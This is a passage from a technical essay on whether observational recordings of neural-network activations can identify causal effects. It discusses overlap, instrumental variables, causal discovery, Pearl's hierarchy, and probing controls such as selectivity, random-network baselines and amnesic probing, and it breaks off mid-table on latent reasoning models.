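We know parts of a network's wiring exactly, so we can make an assumption that we can't make about patients. In the residual example, suppose we know that A affects the output only through the sum S = R + A. Let R lie between 0 and 1, with A = 2R and Y = S². In unmodified runs S = 3R, so the recordings show how Y depends on S for every value of S from 0 to 3.

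At R = 1, do(A = 0) would make the sum S equal to 1. No recorded run has R = 1 and A = 0, but the run with R = ⅓ also has S = 1, and its output was 1. Since the output depends only on the sum, the intervention would give Y = 1. Under do(A = 5), the sum would be 6, and there is no recording of the network's output at that sum.

If R is uniform on this range, the recordings also give the average effect of ablating A. The ordinary output is 9R², which averages 3, and setting A to zero would reduce it to R², which averages ⅓. More generally, the effect of do(A = a) is identifiable for every input when a is between 0 and 2, the range of A. Outside that range, it is identifiable for at most some inputs.

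Puli and colleagues use a related idea. They look for a "surrogate" intervention that has the same effect as the one of interest but lies within the recorded data, and prove that the effect is identifiable when a suitable surrogate exists. In the example, the run with R = ⅓ is the surrogate.

Knowing that the components' contributions add together is less useful in a real transformer. The residual stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and later layers also depend on the streams at other positions in the text. Removing A's contribution will therefore almost never give a combined state that some other prompt produced exactly. A researcher would have to assume that nearby states give similar outputs, or train a model to predict the output from the stream. That model would be a copy of the later layers learned from examples, which a researcher with the weights doesn't need because they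 already have those layers.

### Instruments and front doors

Economists have methods for confounders that nobody recorded, and it is natural to ask whether these could also get around a lack of overlap. One uses an instrumental variable, or instrument. As *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* (2021) puts the conditions, a valid instrument is independent of the confounder and affects the outcome only through the treatment. It must also affect the treatment. Add a third input W to the toy network, independent of X1 and X2, so that A = X1 + W, B = X2 and Y = αA + βB. Then

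Cov(W, Y) / Cov(W, A) = α Var(W) / Var(W) = α

however strongly X1 and X2 correlate. The calculation doesn't use B at all.

Valid instruments for a component A are hard to find. In a fully connected layer, anything that moves A usually moves its neighbours too, and so also affects the output through them. If an instrument W does move A without moving any other unit that matters, then A varies while those units stay fixed, so the data already had at least some overlap. This last point is derived for layered networks with every unit recorded. An instrument is more useful to someone who has the inputs, A and Y but no recordings of the other units. Even then, methods based on instruments can lack overlap. *General Control Functions for Causal Effect Estimation from Instrumental Variables* (2019) describes a case where the variable reconstructed from the instrument removes the confounding but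 violates overlap.

Luo (2026), in *OrthoFormer*, proposes using a transformer's own earlier states as instruments. Luo models each state as depending on the previous one, hₜ = w·hₜ₋₁ + error, where the error contains a hidden confounder that keeps a fraction ρ of its value at each step. The instrument for the previous state is the state k steps back. This instrument is not quite valid because the confounder persists, and Luo says the remaining bias shrinks like ρᵏ but never reaches zero. Increasing k also weakens the instrument.

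Even this seems too optimistic for the simple linear estimator. As k grows, the instrument becomes more weakly related to both the previous state and the error, and the estimate tends towards the larger of w and ρ. This is ρ if the confounder is more persistent than the state. Luo tested the method only on data simulated from this kind of process, with random noise at each step, which the layers of an ordinary trained network don't have.

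Front-door adjustment takes the opposite approach and uses a variable M that lies between treatment and outcome. The standard example is tar in the lungs, if smoking shortens life only through tar and no hidden trait affects tar directly. In the form used by Xu and Gretton (2022), in *A Neural Mean Embedding Approach for Back-door and Front-door Adjustment*, the average outcome is

E[Y | do(a)] = Σ_m p(m | a) Σ_a′ E[Y | a′, m] p(a′)

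The inner sum compares different values of M at the same value of the treatment, so M has to vary while A stays fixed. If M depends only on A, it can't vary in this way. If M also depends on the rest of the stream, it can, but then the rest of the stream may affect both M and the output. The method would work if M = A + W, where W is an independent input that affects the output only through M, but finding such a W would take luck, much as finding a valid instrument does.

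*Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models* (2025) applies front-door adjustment to language models' prompts and answers rather than their activations. It treats bias inside the model as unobservable, which is reasonable when the activations are unavailable.

### Randomness that the model supplies

Language models have one real source of randomness, the sampling of each token. Given the preceding text, the sampling does not depend on anything else that affects the later text, so adjusting for the preceding text blocks every back-door path. Overlap holds for every token with a probability above zero. These probabilities are known exactly, so there is no need to estimate the propensity score.

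To estimate the effect of a token t on some later result Y from n logged runs, one weights each run that contains the token by the inverse of its probability:

E[Y | do(T = t)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ 1[Tᵢ = t] Yᵢ / p(t | cᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the context in run i, and 1[Tᵢ = t] is 1 if the model drew t and 0 otherwise. Imagine that half of the contexts are easy questions, where the model writes "so" with probability 0.8 and ends up right 90% of the time. The other half are hard questions, where it writes "so" with probability 0.2 and is right 30% of the time. The word itself has no effect. Yet the model is right in 78% of the runs with "so" and 42% of the runs without it. Weighting gives

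½ × (0.8 × 0.9 / 0.8) + ½ × (0.2 × 0.3 / 0.2) = 0.6

and the same calculation for runs without "so" also gives 0.6, so the estimated effect is zero, as it should be.

In practice, many systems never draw the least likely tokens, so there is no overlap for those tokens. Also, a run with a token of probability 0.001 gets a weight of 1,000, so a few runs can dominate the estimate. For features of longer passages, such as whether a reply contains an apology, the probability may be hard to calculate. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) suggests replaying the random process until the feature that occurred has come up a fixed number of times, say three. If this takes 12 replays, the weight is 12/3 = 4, and such weights are right on average. Capping the number of replays in effect drops the runs with extreme weights.

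Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, resampled text from individual tokens on seven tasks and found many points, some at punctuation marks, where a different draw led to a very different outcome. They generated new text to do this, whereas the weighting method would use existing logs.

None of this identifies the effect of a component inside the network. A sampled token becomes input to all the components that process it, so it is not a valid instrument for any one of them. Dropout, which sets randomly chosen units to zero during training, comes closer. A training log that includes which units were zeroed is in effect data from a randomised ablation experiment on every unit, with known probabilities. But the data show the effect of removing a unit while the network is still learning and other units are also missing.

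A sharp cutoff can sometimes substitute for randomness when estimating a causal effect. Tokenisers build their vocabularies by ranking candidate word fragments and keeping those above a cutoff, so a fragment's rank determines whether it is included. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) uses this ranking to estimate how inclusion changes the probability a model gives to the corresponding text. Fragments just above and just below the cutoff should be similar in other respects, so they can be compared even though the ranks of included and excluded fragments don't overlap.

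The same design could work for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to the few subnetworks with the highest scores. Two tokens with almost identical streams can fall on opposite sides of a routing boundary and so go to different experts. A jump in the output at the boundary would be the effect of switching experts, though only for tokens close to the boundary. Most components have no such boundary, so the design doesn't work for them.

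### Attempts on recorded activations

Few researchers seem to have tried to estimate a component's effect by adjusting for other activations. Narendra, Sankaran and colleagues (2018) considered doing so in *Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference*, which studied filters, the units of a convolutional layer, in image classifiers. They wrote down the adjustment formula with a filter's parents as Z, but decided against using it because there were too many variables. In one network, a filter with 256 parents would need a table with 2²⁵⁶ rows, about 10⁷⁷, even if each parent had only two possible values.

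Instead, they summarised each filter's response as a single number and fitted regressions that predict each filter from the layer before. To rank filters by importance, they set each filter to zero in turn in the fitted model and measured how much the model's accuracy fell. The data were not purely observational, because they also included results from zeroing a random 10% of filters in a layer.

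| Network | Accuracy of the fitted model | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 90.2% | 91.0% |
| LeNet-5 | 83.0% | 70.6% |
| ResNet-32 | 72.7% | 92.4% |

The fitted model's accuracy was similar to VGG19's, but this does not show that it predicts the effect of removing a filter. For LeNet-5, the fitted model was more accurate than the network it was supposed to imitate, so the two must have disagreed on at least 12% of the images. The poor result for ResNet-32 may have to do with its skip connections, since the fitted model had arrows only from one layer to the next.

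A deeper problem than the table's size is that a filter's parents determine its activation. With complete recordings, a table of any size would therefore be empty wherever a comparison was needed. Reducing each filter to one number hides this problem because the summaries no longer determine each other exactly, so there appears to be overlap. But the details they leave out can affect both a filter and the output.

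In *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) also built a causal model from compressed summaries, using autoencoders to extract concepts from an image classifier's activations. In *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023) considered the effects of input features rather than inner components. Their definition of identifiability covers only distributions in which every combination of values has positive probability. That condition can be a fair approximation for inputs such as education and income, but it is false for activations computed from one another.

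Activations are better suited to adjusting for confounders outside the network. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) uses sparse autoencoder features of documents as a proxy for a confounder, such as whether a newsgroup post is about computers. The network does not compute the treatment in this setting, so the features can carry information about the confounder without determining the treatment.

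## Can patterns of dependence recover the causal graph?

Using the back-door formula requires knowing the causal graph. Causal discovery, as Schölkopf and von Kügelgen describe it in *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022), tries to infer properties of the graph and its functions from data. The classic methods use only information about which variables are independent, either outright or when certain others are held fixed.

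Suppose Y is directly connected to both X and Z, but X and Z are not directly connected to each other. The arrows can point in four ways.

| Graph | X and Z | X and Z with Y held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: X → Y → Z | dependent | independent |
| Reversed chain: X ← Y ← Z | dependent | independent |
| Fork: X ← Y → Z | dependent | independent |
| Collider: X → Y ← Z | independent | dependent |

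In the chains and the fork, all the dependence between X and Z runs through Y, so holding Y fixed removes it. In the collider, holding Y fixed creates a dependence, which is why A and B had a correlation of −½ among the successful runs of the OR network. Recordings can therefore identify the collider, but they can't distinguish the other three graphs, which share one pattern of dependence. Graphs that share a pattern in this way are called Markov equivalent. Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020), in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, cite the general result that graphs are equivalent if they have the same connections, ignoring direction, and the same colliders, counting only those whose two causes aren't directly connected.

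Recovering a graph from independences takes two assumptions, both about separation. A set of variables separates X from Z if it blocks every path between them. It blocks a path either by containing a non-collider on the path or by leaving out some collider on it and everything that collider affects. The Markov condition is that variables separated in the graph are independent in the data, given the separating set. The faithfulness condition is the converse, that every independence in the data comes from a separation in the graph.

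The best-known method is the PC algorithm. *Algebraic Statistics in Practice* (2019) describes it as starting with an edge between every pair of variables. The algorithm deletes an edge if it finds any set of other variables, possibly empty, that makes the pair independent. Then it looks for colliders to work out the directions of edges. On data from a noisy chain, it deletes the edge between X and Z and returns X – Y – Z without arrowheads.

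### What the order of computation settles

In a network, we know which way the arrows point because an activation can only affect what the network computes later. If X, Y and Z come from successive layers, the reversed chain and the fork are impossible. Markov-equivalent graphs of any size have the same connections, so they are the same graph once the order of computation fixes every direction.

The architecture shows which arrows are possible but not which of them matter for a given behaviour. The toy network has an arrow from A to Y even when the rule is Y = B, and we want a method that deletes it. Interventions can already test arrows one at a time, so recordings are appealing mainly because they take little compute.

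This works only if a causal arrow between two variables makes them statistically dependent, and in the earlier XOR network it doesn't. A and Y are independent, as are B and Y, so the PC algorithm deletes both edges at its first step. Marx and colleagues propose a weaker assumption under which a method also checks whether a variable depends on two others jointly. This check detects the XOR but can't identify the collider from the data, because each of the three variables is the XOR of the other two. In a network, the order of computation identifies Y as the collider because Y is computed last.

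Defenders of faithfulness point out that exact violations are rare in one sense. Marx and colleagues cite a proof that these violations have measure zero among linear-Gaussian and discrete systems, so randomly drawn coefficients will almost never cancel exactly. I would not rely on this result for trained networks, because their weights are not drawn at random.

 Training could even favour cancellation, for instance if a later component learns to remove what an earlier one wrote.

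Near-cancellations are also a problem, because a finite sample can't distinguish them from exact ones. With p variables and n runs, the PC algorithm needs every real dependence to produce a partial correlation above roughly √(log p / n). For 16,000 autoencoder directions and 10,000 runs, this threshold is about 0.03, and the algorithm has to classify 128 million pairs correctly. Newer methods that use neural networks to learn the graph have the same problem. Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) found in *Since Faithfulness Fails* that such methods could not reliably recover even small graphs from fairly large samples, and identified violations of faithfulness as a critical bottleneck.

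### When one variable determines another

Determinism violates faithfulness in a more basic way. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (Günther, Ninad and Runge, 2023) gives the example of a chain X → Y → Z in which Y = f(X). Once we know X, learning Y adds no information about Z. Y is therefore independent of Z given X, and the PC algorithm deletes the true edge between Y and Z.

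For instance, let X be 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, let Y be 1 if X is above 2 and 0 otherwise, and let Z copy Y except for a random flip in 10% of runs. The algorithm deletes the edge Y – Z because Y and Z are independent given X, and it deletes X – Z because X and Z are independent given Y. This leaves Z with no edges, even though it agrees with Y in 90% of runs.

If the recorded variables include the network's input, holding the input fixed makes every activation constant, so any two activations are trivially independent. The algorithm therefore deletes every edge between components, whatever the network computes.

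Leaving out the input may not help, because activations can stand in for it. A transformer's last-token state almost always determines the prompt, as the previous section explained. Take the last-token states at three successive layers. Any one of them fixes the prompt and with it the other two, so each pair is independent given the third and all three edges go. (Practical versions of the algorithm test fewer sets, and might keep one edge depending on the order of the tests.)

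Recording few enough activations would stop them from determining one another, but the unrecorded ones would then act as hidden common causes, which the PC algorithm assumes do not exist. Adjustment had much the same problem, because blocking the back-door paths tended to remove the overlap.

Yang, Ghassami and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations*, showed what can still be recovered when all relationships are linear. In their model, each variable is a weighted sum of earlier variables and independent outside sources. Variables may share sources, so one variable can be an exact function of two others. Every variable is a mixture of the sources, and if the sources are not Gaussian, independent component analysis (a technique for separating mixed signals) can estimate the mixing weights from recordings alone.

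The mixing weights determine the graph only under further conditions. A variable must contain at least one source that each of its direct causes lacks, and effects must not cancel. It must also be possible to tell whether a source reached a variable directly or through another recorded variable. This last condition is hard to meet. If A = s₁, B = s₂ and C = s₁ + s₂, the recordings are identical whether C adds A and B or receives both sources directly. The wiring of a plain layered network rules out the second possibility, but skip connections allow both.

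The condition on sources is a serious restriction for neural networks because all the variation enters at the input. In a fully connected first layer, every unit normally depends on all of the sources, so the second layer has no new ones to add. Yang and colleagues show that causal discovery can be possible in a deterministic system, but language models, which have nonlinear layers and dependent input tokens, are far from the case they solved.

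### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved a limit that applies to every method, including those that use information in the distribution that independence tests ignore. They consider all acyclic structural causal models with finitely many recorded variables, each with finitely many possible values, and put no restriction on how the outside variables depend on each other.

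By their definition, a higher level of Pearl's hierarchy collapses to a lower one for a given model if every model that has the same recorded variables and matches the given model on the lower level also matches it on the higher level. If intervention collapsed to association, for example, unlimited recordings would be enough to determine every causal effect. The causal hierarchy theorem states that the set of models in which any collapse occurs has Lebesgue measure zero.

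"Almost all models" means all except a set with zero volume (Lebesgue measure) in a space of models. Each point in this space represents a class of models that agree on all three levels, and the space is a convex region of K dimensions with coordinates between 0 and 1. The points with a collapse take up no volume, so a model drawn from any smooth distribution over the space has probability zero of being one of them.

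Particular models can still be exceptions, and a trained network is hardly a random draw. If X is a fair coin and Y copies X, the results of all interventions determine all counterfactuals. But the gap between the first two levels, observation and intervention, has no exceptions. According to *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, for every model there is another with the same observational distribution and different causal effects. So even if a network is deterministic, recordings alone can't identify its causal effects without assumptions about the graph.

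One of the chapter's examples is a mechanism that has no effect in unmodified runs. It compares two models in which X and Y are independent fair bits when nothing is modified. In the first, neither variable affects the other. In the second, there are also two independent hidden fair bits, U₁ and U₂. X is 1 exactly when U₁ = U₂, and Y copies U₁, except that Y is also 1 if X = 1, U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1. This combination can't occur in an unmodified run, because X is 0 whenever the hidden bits differ. Under do(X = 1), it occurs in a quarter of runs and raises the probability that Y = 1 from ½ to ¾.

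The toy network's log in which A always equals B is a simpler case. The rules Y = A and Y = B both fit this log but give A different effects. Both rules also fit the same wiring diagram, with arrows from A and B into Y, so knowing the diagram is not enough to determine A's effect here.

Knowing the wiring would be enough with full overlap, meaning that every combination of each component's inputs occurs in the recordings. Suppose we know that Y depends only on A and B, and all four combinations of A and B occur. The recordings then show the output for every combination, which gives us the complete rule for Y, so we can calculate the result of any intervention. The same reasoning extends to a whole network. The theorem's rival models either contradict the known wiring or differ on combinations that never occur, and with full overlap there are no such combinations. Bareinboim and colleagues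 stress that the theorem does not make causal inference impossible, since much of the field studies which assumptions allow it.

*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves a related theorem using a different notion of size. Substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, meaning one that is topologically negligible.

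### Combinations that no run reaches

Once the wiring is known, the remaining uncertainty is about what each function does on inputs it never receives. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) counts the possibilities for networks of binary variables. In the paper, a cell is one variable together with one combination of its parents' values. Without noise, a model that fits the data perfectly must be right on every observed cell but can take either value on each unobserved one, so m unobserved cells leave 2ᵐ models. In the log where A always equals B, two combinations of A and B never occur, so 2² = 4 rules fit the log.

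More data fills in rare cells, but it can't fill in cells with probability zero. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that this limits the accuracy of any method that relies on recordings. In the worst case, its expected error on interventions is at least half the largest disagreement between two models that fit the recordings. On input (0, 0), the rules Y = A and Y = B disagree about both do(A = 1) and do(B = 1). If only these two interventions are tested, no such method can guarantee an error rate below ½, the rate for guessing.

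They also trained image classifiers on 60,000 coloured pictures of three handwritten digits, in which ink colour varied with digit size. The networks made no errors on held-out pictures of the same kind. But when the researchers edited single digits so that shape and colour could disagree, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels on 26% of edits, as often as colour-based labels do.

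Their remedy is to keep choosing edits on which the remaining candidate explanations disagree, until the candidates agree on every permitted edit. This took an average of 13.6 edits per image. It guarantees correct predictions for the permitted edits if the true explanation was among the original candidates. When a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, the guarantee could fail without warning, though twenty random checks detected 69% of these failures.

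### A microprocessor as a test case

These results concern what recordings can establish in principle. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscience methods on a system that engineers fully understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor chip that ran early home computers, as it started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

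| Analysis | Result | How it compares with the known design |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their wiring | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,565 removals had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, and the other 385 affected only some games | No transistor is specific to a game; they carry out simple functions such as addition |
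| Tuning to the brightness of the latest pixel | Strong for a small number of transistors | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
| Joint activity of 64 transistors | Very weak correlations between most pairs, but strong coordination overall | Simple interactions produce both |
| Average activity by region | Rhythms resembling those of a brain | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
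| Granger causality between regions | Some correct links, some wrong or missing | See below |
| Reducing all activity to six components | Some components matched the clock and the read-write signal | The signals are real but explain little about how the chip processes information |

Granger causality is the closest of these methods to causal discovery. It counts one signal as a cause of another if the first signal's past improves predictions of the second beyond what the second's own past allows. The analysis correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator and that the decoders affect the status bits. But in Donkey Kong it wrongly found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

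Jonas and Kording wanted to describe the chip in terms of registers, adders and instructions, which is the most ambitious of the three claims about a role. They removed transistors, which is an intervention, and that didn't reveal the adders either, so a lack of interventions can't be the whole reason they fell short. The narrow range of behaviour probably mattered a good deal. The chip only started up games, and Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors could have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation.

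### Graphs learned from activations

To run causal discovery on a language model, one must first decide what to treat as a variable, since each attention head or layer outputs a vector. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (Ninad, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) compares three options. Treating each coordinate as a variable reintroduces the problem of determinism, because coordinates of one vector may nearly determine each other. Summarising each vector by one number can lose the relevant part. If a later layer depends on a head's output only along a direction in which that output varies little, the first principal component (the direction of greatest variation) will miss the connection. Ninad and colleagues prefer the third option, testing whole vectors, but reliable independence tests are hard to construct in high dimensions.

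Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) made a direct attempt to recover a causal graph in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*. They trained sparse autoencoders with 256 directions on layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium and fitted a directed graph to the 64 most often active directions. On three reasoning benchmarks, the graphs had between 226 and 260 arrows.

The correct number of causal edges between the directions is zero, because they all come from the same layer, and within a single run no layer-12 activation affects another. The dependences must come from the prompts and the earlier layers, or from the autoencoder, which keeps exactly 13 directions active, so one direction being active can prevent another from being active.

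Meherab and colleagues report that removing the best-connected directions had on average 5.65 times the effect of removing random ones. They calculated these effects from the fitted graph and never reran GPT-2, so the result doesn't test whether the graph matches the model's causal structure. The effect of one direction on another was its activation multiplied by the fitted weight of the arrow between them. Many of the random directions had no outgoing arrows, so their effect was zero by construction.

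Other researchers have tested their graphs by intervening on the network. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) builds a graph across layers from autoencoder directions that tend to be active together. It then intervenes on groups of connected directions and measures how far the output distribution shifts. This test can confirm that a group affects the output, but not that any particular arrow within it is correct. Harradon and colleagues learned their graph of an image classifier's concepts from interventions rather than passive recordings.

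*Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability* (2026) tests individual arrows. It ranks candidates by a cheaper method and re-evaluates them by patching, which here means restoring a component's activation from a clean prompt during a run on a corrupted one. If E(u) is the resulting gain in the output score, the weight of an arrow from u to a later component v is the average of

E(u, v) − E(u)

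The paper interprets a large positive weight as a sign that v passes on part of u's effect, but simple cases suggest otherwise. If u and v are unconnected and each adds 1 to the score, patching both gains 2 and patching u alone gains 1, so the weight is 1. If u affects the score only through v, and v depends only on u, patching u already restores v, so the weight is 0. The measure can therefore put an arrow between two unconnected components and none between the components of a perfect chain, even though it is calculated entirely from real interventions.

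## What do probes and other readouts of activations establish?

Most work on recorded activations is about what one can read off a component's activation, not about recovering a graph. Researchers have several standard methods for this, and each estimates a different quantity.

### Four ways to read activations

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. To find out whether a layer contains a word's part of speech, a researcher runs labelled text through the network, stores the layer's activation h for each word, and fits weights w and a constant b so that

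p(noun | h) = σ(w · h + b)

is high for nouns and low for other words. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The network itself stays fixed. The probe's accuracy on new words estimates how well a linear function of h can predict the property on inputs of this kind. Joshi and colleagues call this estimand decodability, and place it on the lowest level of Pearl's hierarchy, association.

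The logit lens needs no training. A language model's last step multiplies the final hidden state by an output matrix, which gives every token a score. The logit lens applies the same step to an earlier hidden state and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Since each layer adds its output to the residual stream, these are the tokens the model would predict if all the later layers added nothing. The list doesn't show whether the full network treats a token as an intermediate result, which is often what users of the lens want to know.

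An attention map shows the weights that an attention head gives to different positions in the text. The head's output is a weighted sum, Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is a vector computed from position j and the weights αⱼ add up to 1. The map leaves out the vectors, so its estimand is only the share of one position's attention that goes to another. A position with a weight of 0.9 contributes nothing if its vector is zero, and later layers may not use the head's output.

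Researchers find top-activating examples by sorting a dataset by a component's activation. A person or a language model then describes what the highest-ranked inputs have in common. This method estimates how common a property is among inputs with extreme activations, which can differ greatly from how often the property triggers the component. For example, if a neuron responds to only 1% of French sentences and to nothing else, its top 20 examples will still all be French.

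### Why decoding does not show use

A probe that predicts a property of the input from layer 5 activations depends only on layers 1 to 5. Replacing every later layer with random numbers would not change the probe's accuracy. A better probe can't fix this, because its data contain no information about the later layers. A probe that predicts the network's output does depend on the later layers, but its accuracy may come from confounding.

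Even finding that a layer contains some information can be close to trivial. A transformer's last-token state almost always determines the prompt, so a powerful enough probe could in principle decode any property of the prompt from it. Probing results therefore always depend on the kind of probe. The first controls were designed to separate what the probe had learned from what was already easy to read from the network's activations.

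### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the best-known early control in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used the same label for that word in every sentence. A probe can learn this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

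They tested probes on ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the second could have memorised almost any labelling. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. The ranking of ELMo's layers also depended on the measure, with the first layer giving slightly higher accuracy and the second giving higher selectivity.

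*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. In the real task, using context also helps, so the gap between the two scores partly reflects this difference.

Control tasks are still in use, and researchers now adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when patched in. Early states work more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat this control, by an average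 of 0.284 in AUC for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model. (An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the property. This is reasonable if "encodes" means that the property is easier to read than arbitrary labels. But the network's layers may not have made the property easier to read, since it may already be easy to read from the word embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer.

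### Random networks

Running the same analysis on a network with random weights can show how much the trained layers contribute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The researchers used standard statistics and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond.

The paper's counterpart to the salmon is BERT, a language model, with all its weights randomised so that it retains nothing from training. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. Then they tested whether each principal component of each layer correlated with whether the review was positive. Some correlations were significant at p < 0.05.

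The paper deliberately omits any correction for multiple comparisons. In a hypothetical set of 600 tests with no real correlations, about 30 would pass the 0.05 threshold by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.00008. According to the paper, its individually weak correlations would probably not survive such a correction.

A probe on the same random network also predicted sentiment better than chance. Here a correction may be no help, because the accuracy need not be a fluke. Random layers scramble information about the words in a sentence without destroying it, and words like "awful" really do predict a bad review. The right comparison is with other random networks. In a larger experiment, the researchers trained probes on 1,000 sentences, using both the trained BERT and 100 randomised copies, and calculated

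p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies.

Two other findings partly survived. In the part-of-speech test, all layers again beat the simple baseline, but only the middle layers beat the random networks. The third test measured how well a linear probe could predict the latitude and longitude of named places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. The word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. This fell to about 38% after the embeddings passed through randomised layers, and the trained model's final layers were clearly above that baseline. Much of the location information was therefore already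 in the embeddings, but training had added to it.

The trained network may still use sentiment despite the tie with random networks, because its later layers can use information that earlier ones merely pass along. Also, 1,000 sentences may be too few to detect a modest improvement, and the trained BERT's advantage grew towards the later layers.

### Removing what the probe found

Amnesic probing goes beyond readout by deleting the decoded information and checking whether the network's behaviour changes. To delete a single direction w from an activation h, one subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

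h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to predict a property from BERT's activations, then deleted the directions it used. They repeated this on the remaining activations until no linear classifier did meaningfully better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

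Before any deletion, BERT predicted 94.1% of words correctly. Deleting information about coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered this to 61.9%, while deleting random directions lowered it to 89.7%. A probe identified the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy and the ends with 83%, compared with 59% for guessing, but deleting information about these boundaries slightly improved word prediction. Across six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for the task was only 0.085.

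Phrase boundaries were decodable but apparently unused when BERT could see the words it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid those words, as in BERT's training, deleting information about phrase starts and ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, over three times as much as deleting random directions. In both tests, they deleted information only just before the output, and they suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries at an earlier stage.

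The method of deletion mattered even more. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the tests. The original procedure deleted 779, 765 and 240 directions for the three properties. Mean projection deletes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average activation and the average of the others, so it deleted 41, 45 and 12. The table shows BERT's word-prediction accuracy after each deletion, compared with 94.1% before.

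| Property deleted | Original procedure | As many random directions | Mean projection | As many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

The original procedure did less damage than random deletion for two of the three properties, so its large effects are no evidence that BERT uses those two. Mean projection passes the control for all three. LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a property, also passes. But the size of the effect is still uncertain, because deleting coarse parts of speech causes a drop of 21 points with the original procedure, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE.

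Deleting a property from activations can fail by leaving some of the information about it behind or by damaging other information. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measured both kinds of failure with separately trained probes, on sentences where BERT had to make a verb agree with its subject. Every method tested involved a tradeoff between the two, and none was reliable in all layers. Methods that delete a property were much less reliable than methods that change its value, such as from singular to plural. Because these measurements rely on probes, they can miss information in a form that the probes can't detect.

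If a deletion passes its controls and changes behaviour, that is fairly good evidence that the network uses something in the deleted directions. A null result is harder to interpret, because the information may remain in nonlinear form or in another component.

### Patterns in latent thoughts

Another control is a matched model, trained in much the same way but without the mechanism that a readout supposedly reveals. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) applied this control to latent reasoning models. These models feed their hidden state back in as the next input several times before answering, instead of writing out their reasoning as an ordinary language model does. Each hidden state fed back this way is called a latent thought. Earlier researchers had found patterns in latent thoughts that looked like a graph search or a scratchpad for arithmetic.

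Aswal and colleagues trained several versions of GPT-2, a small language model, separately on following links through a graph and on solving arithmetic word problems. At test time, they removed the latent thoughts from the versions that had them. The table gives those versions' accuracy before and after removal.

| Version of GPT-2 | How it differs | Graph task | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
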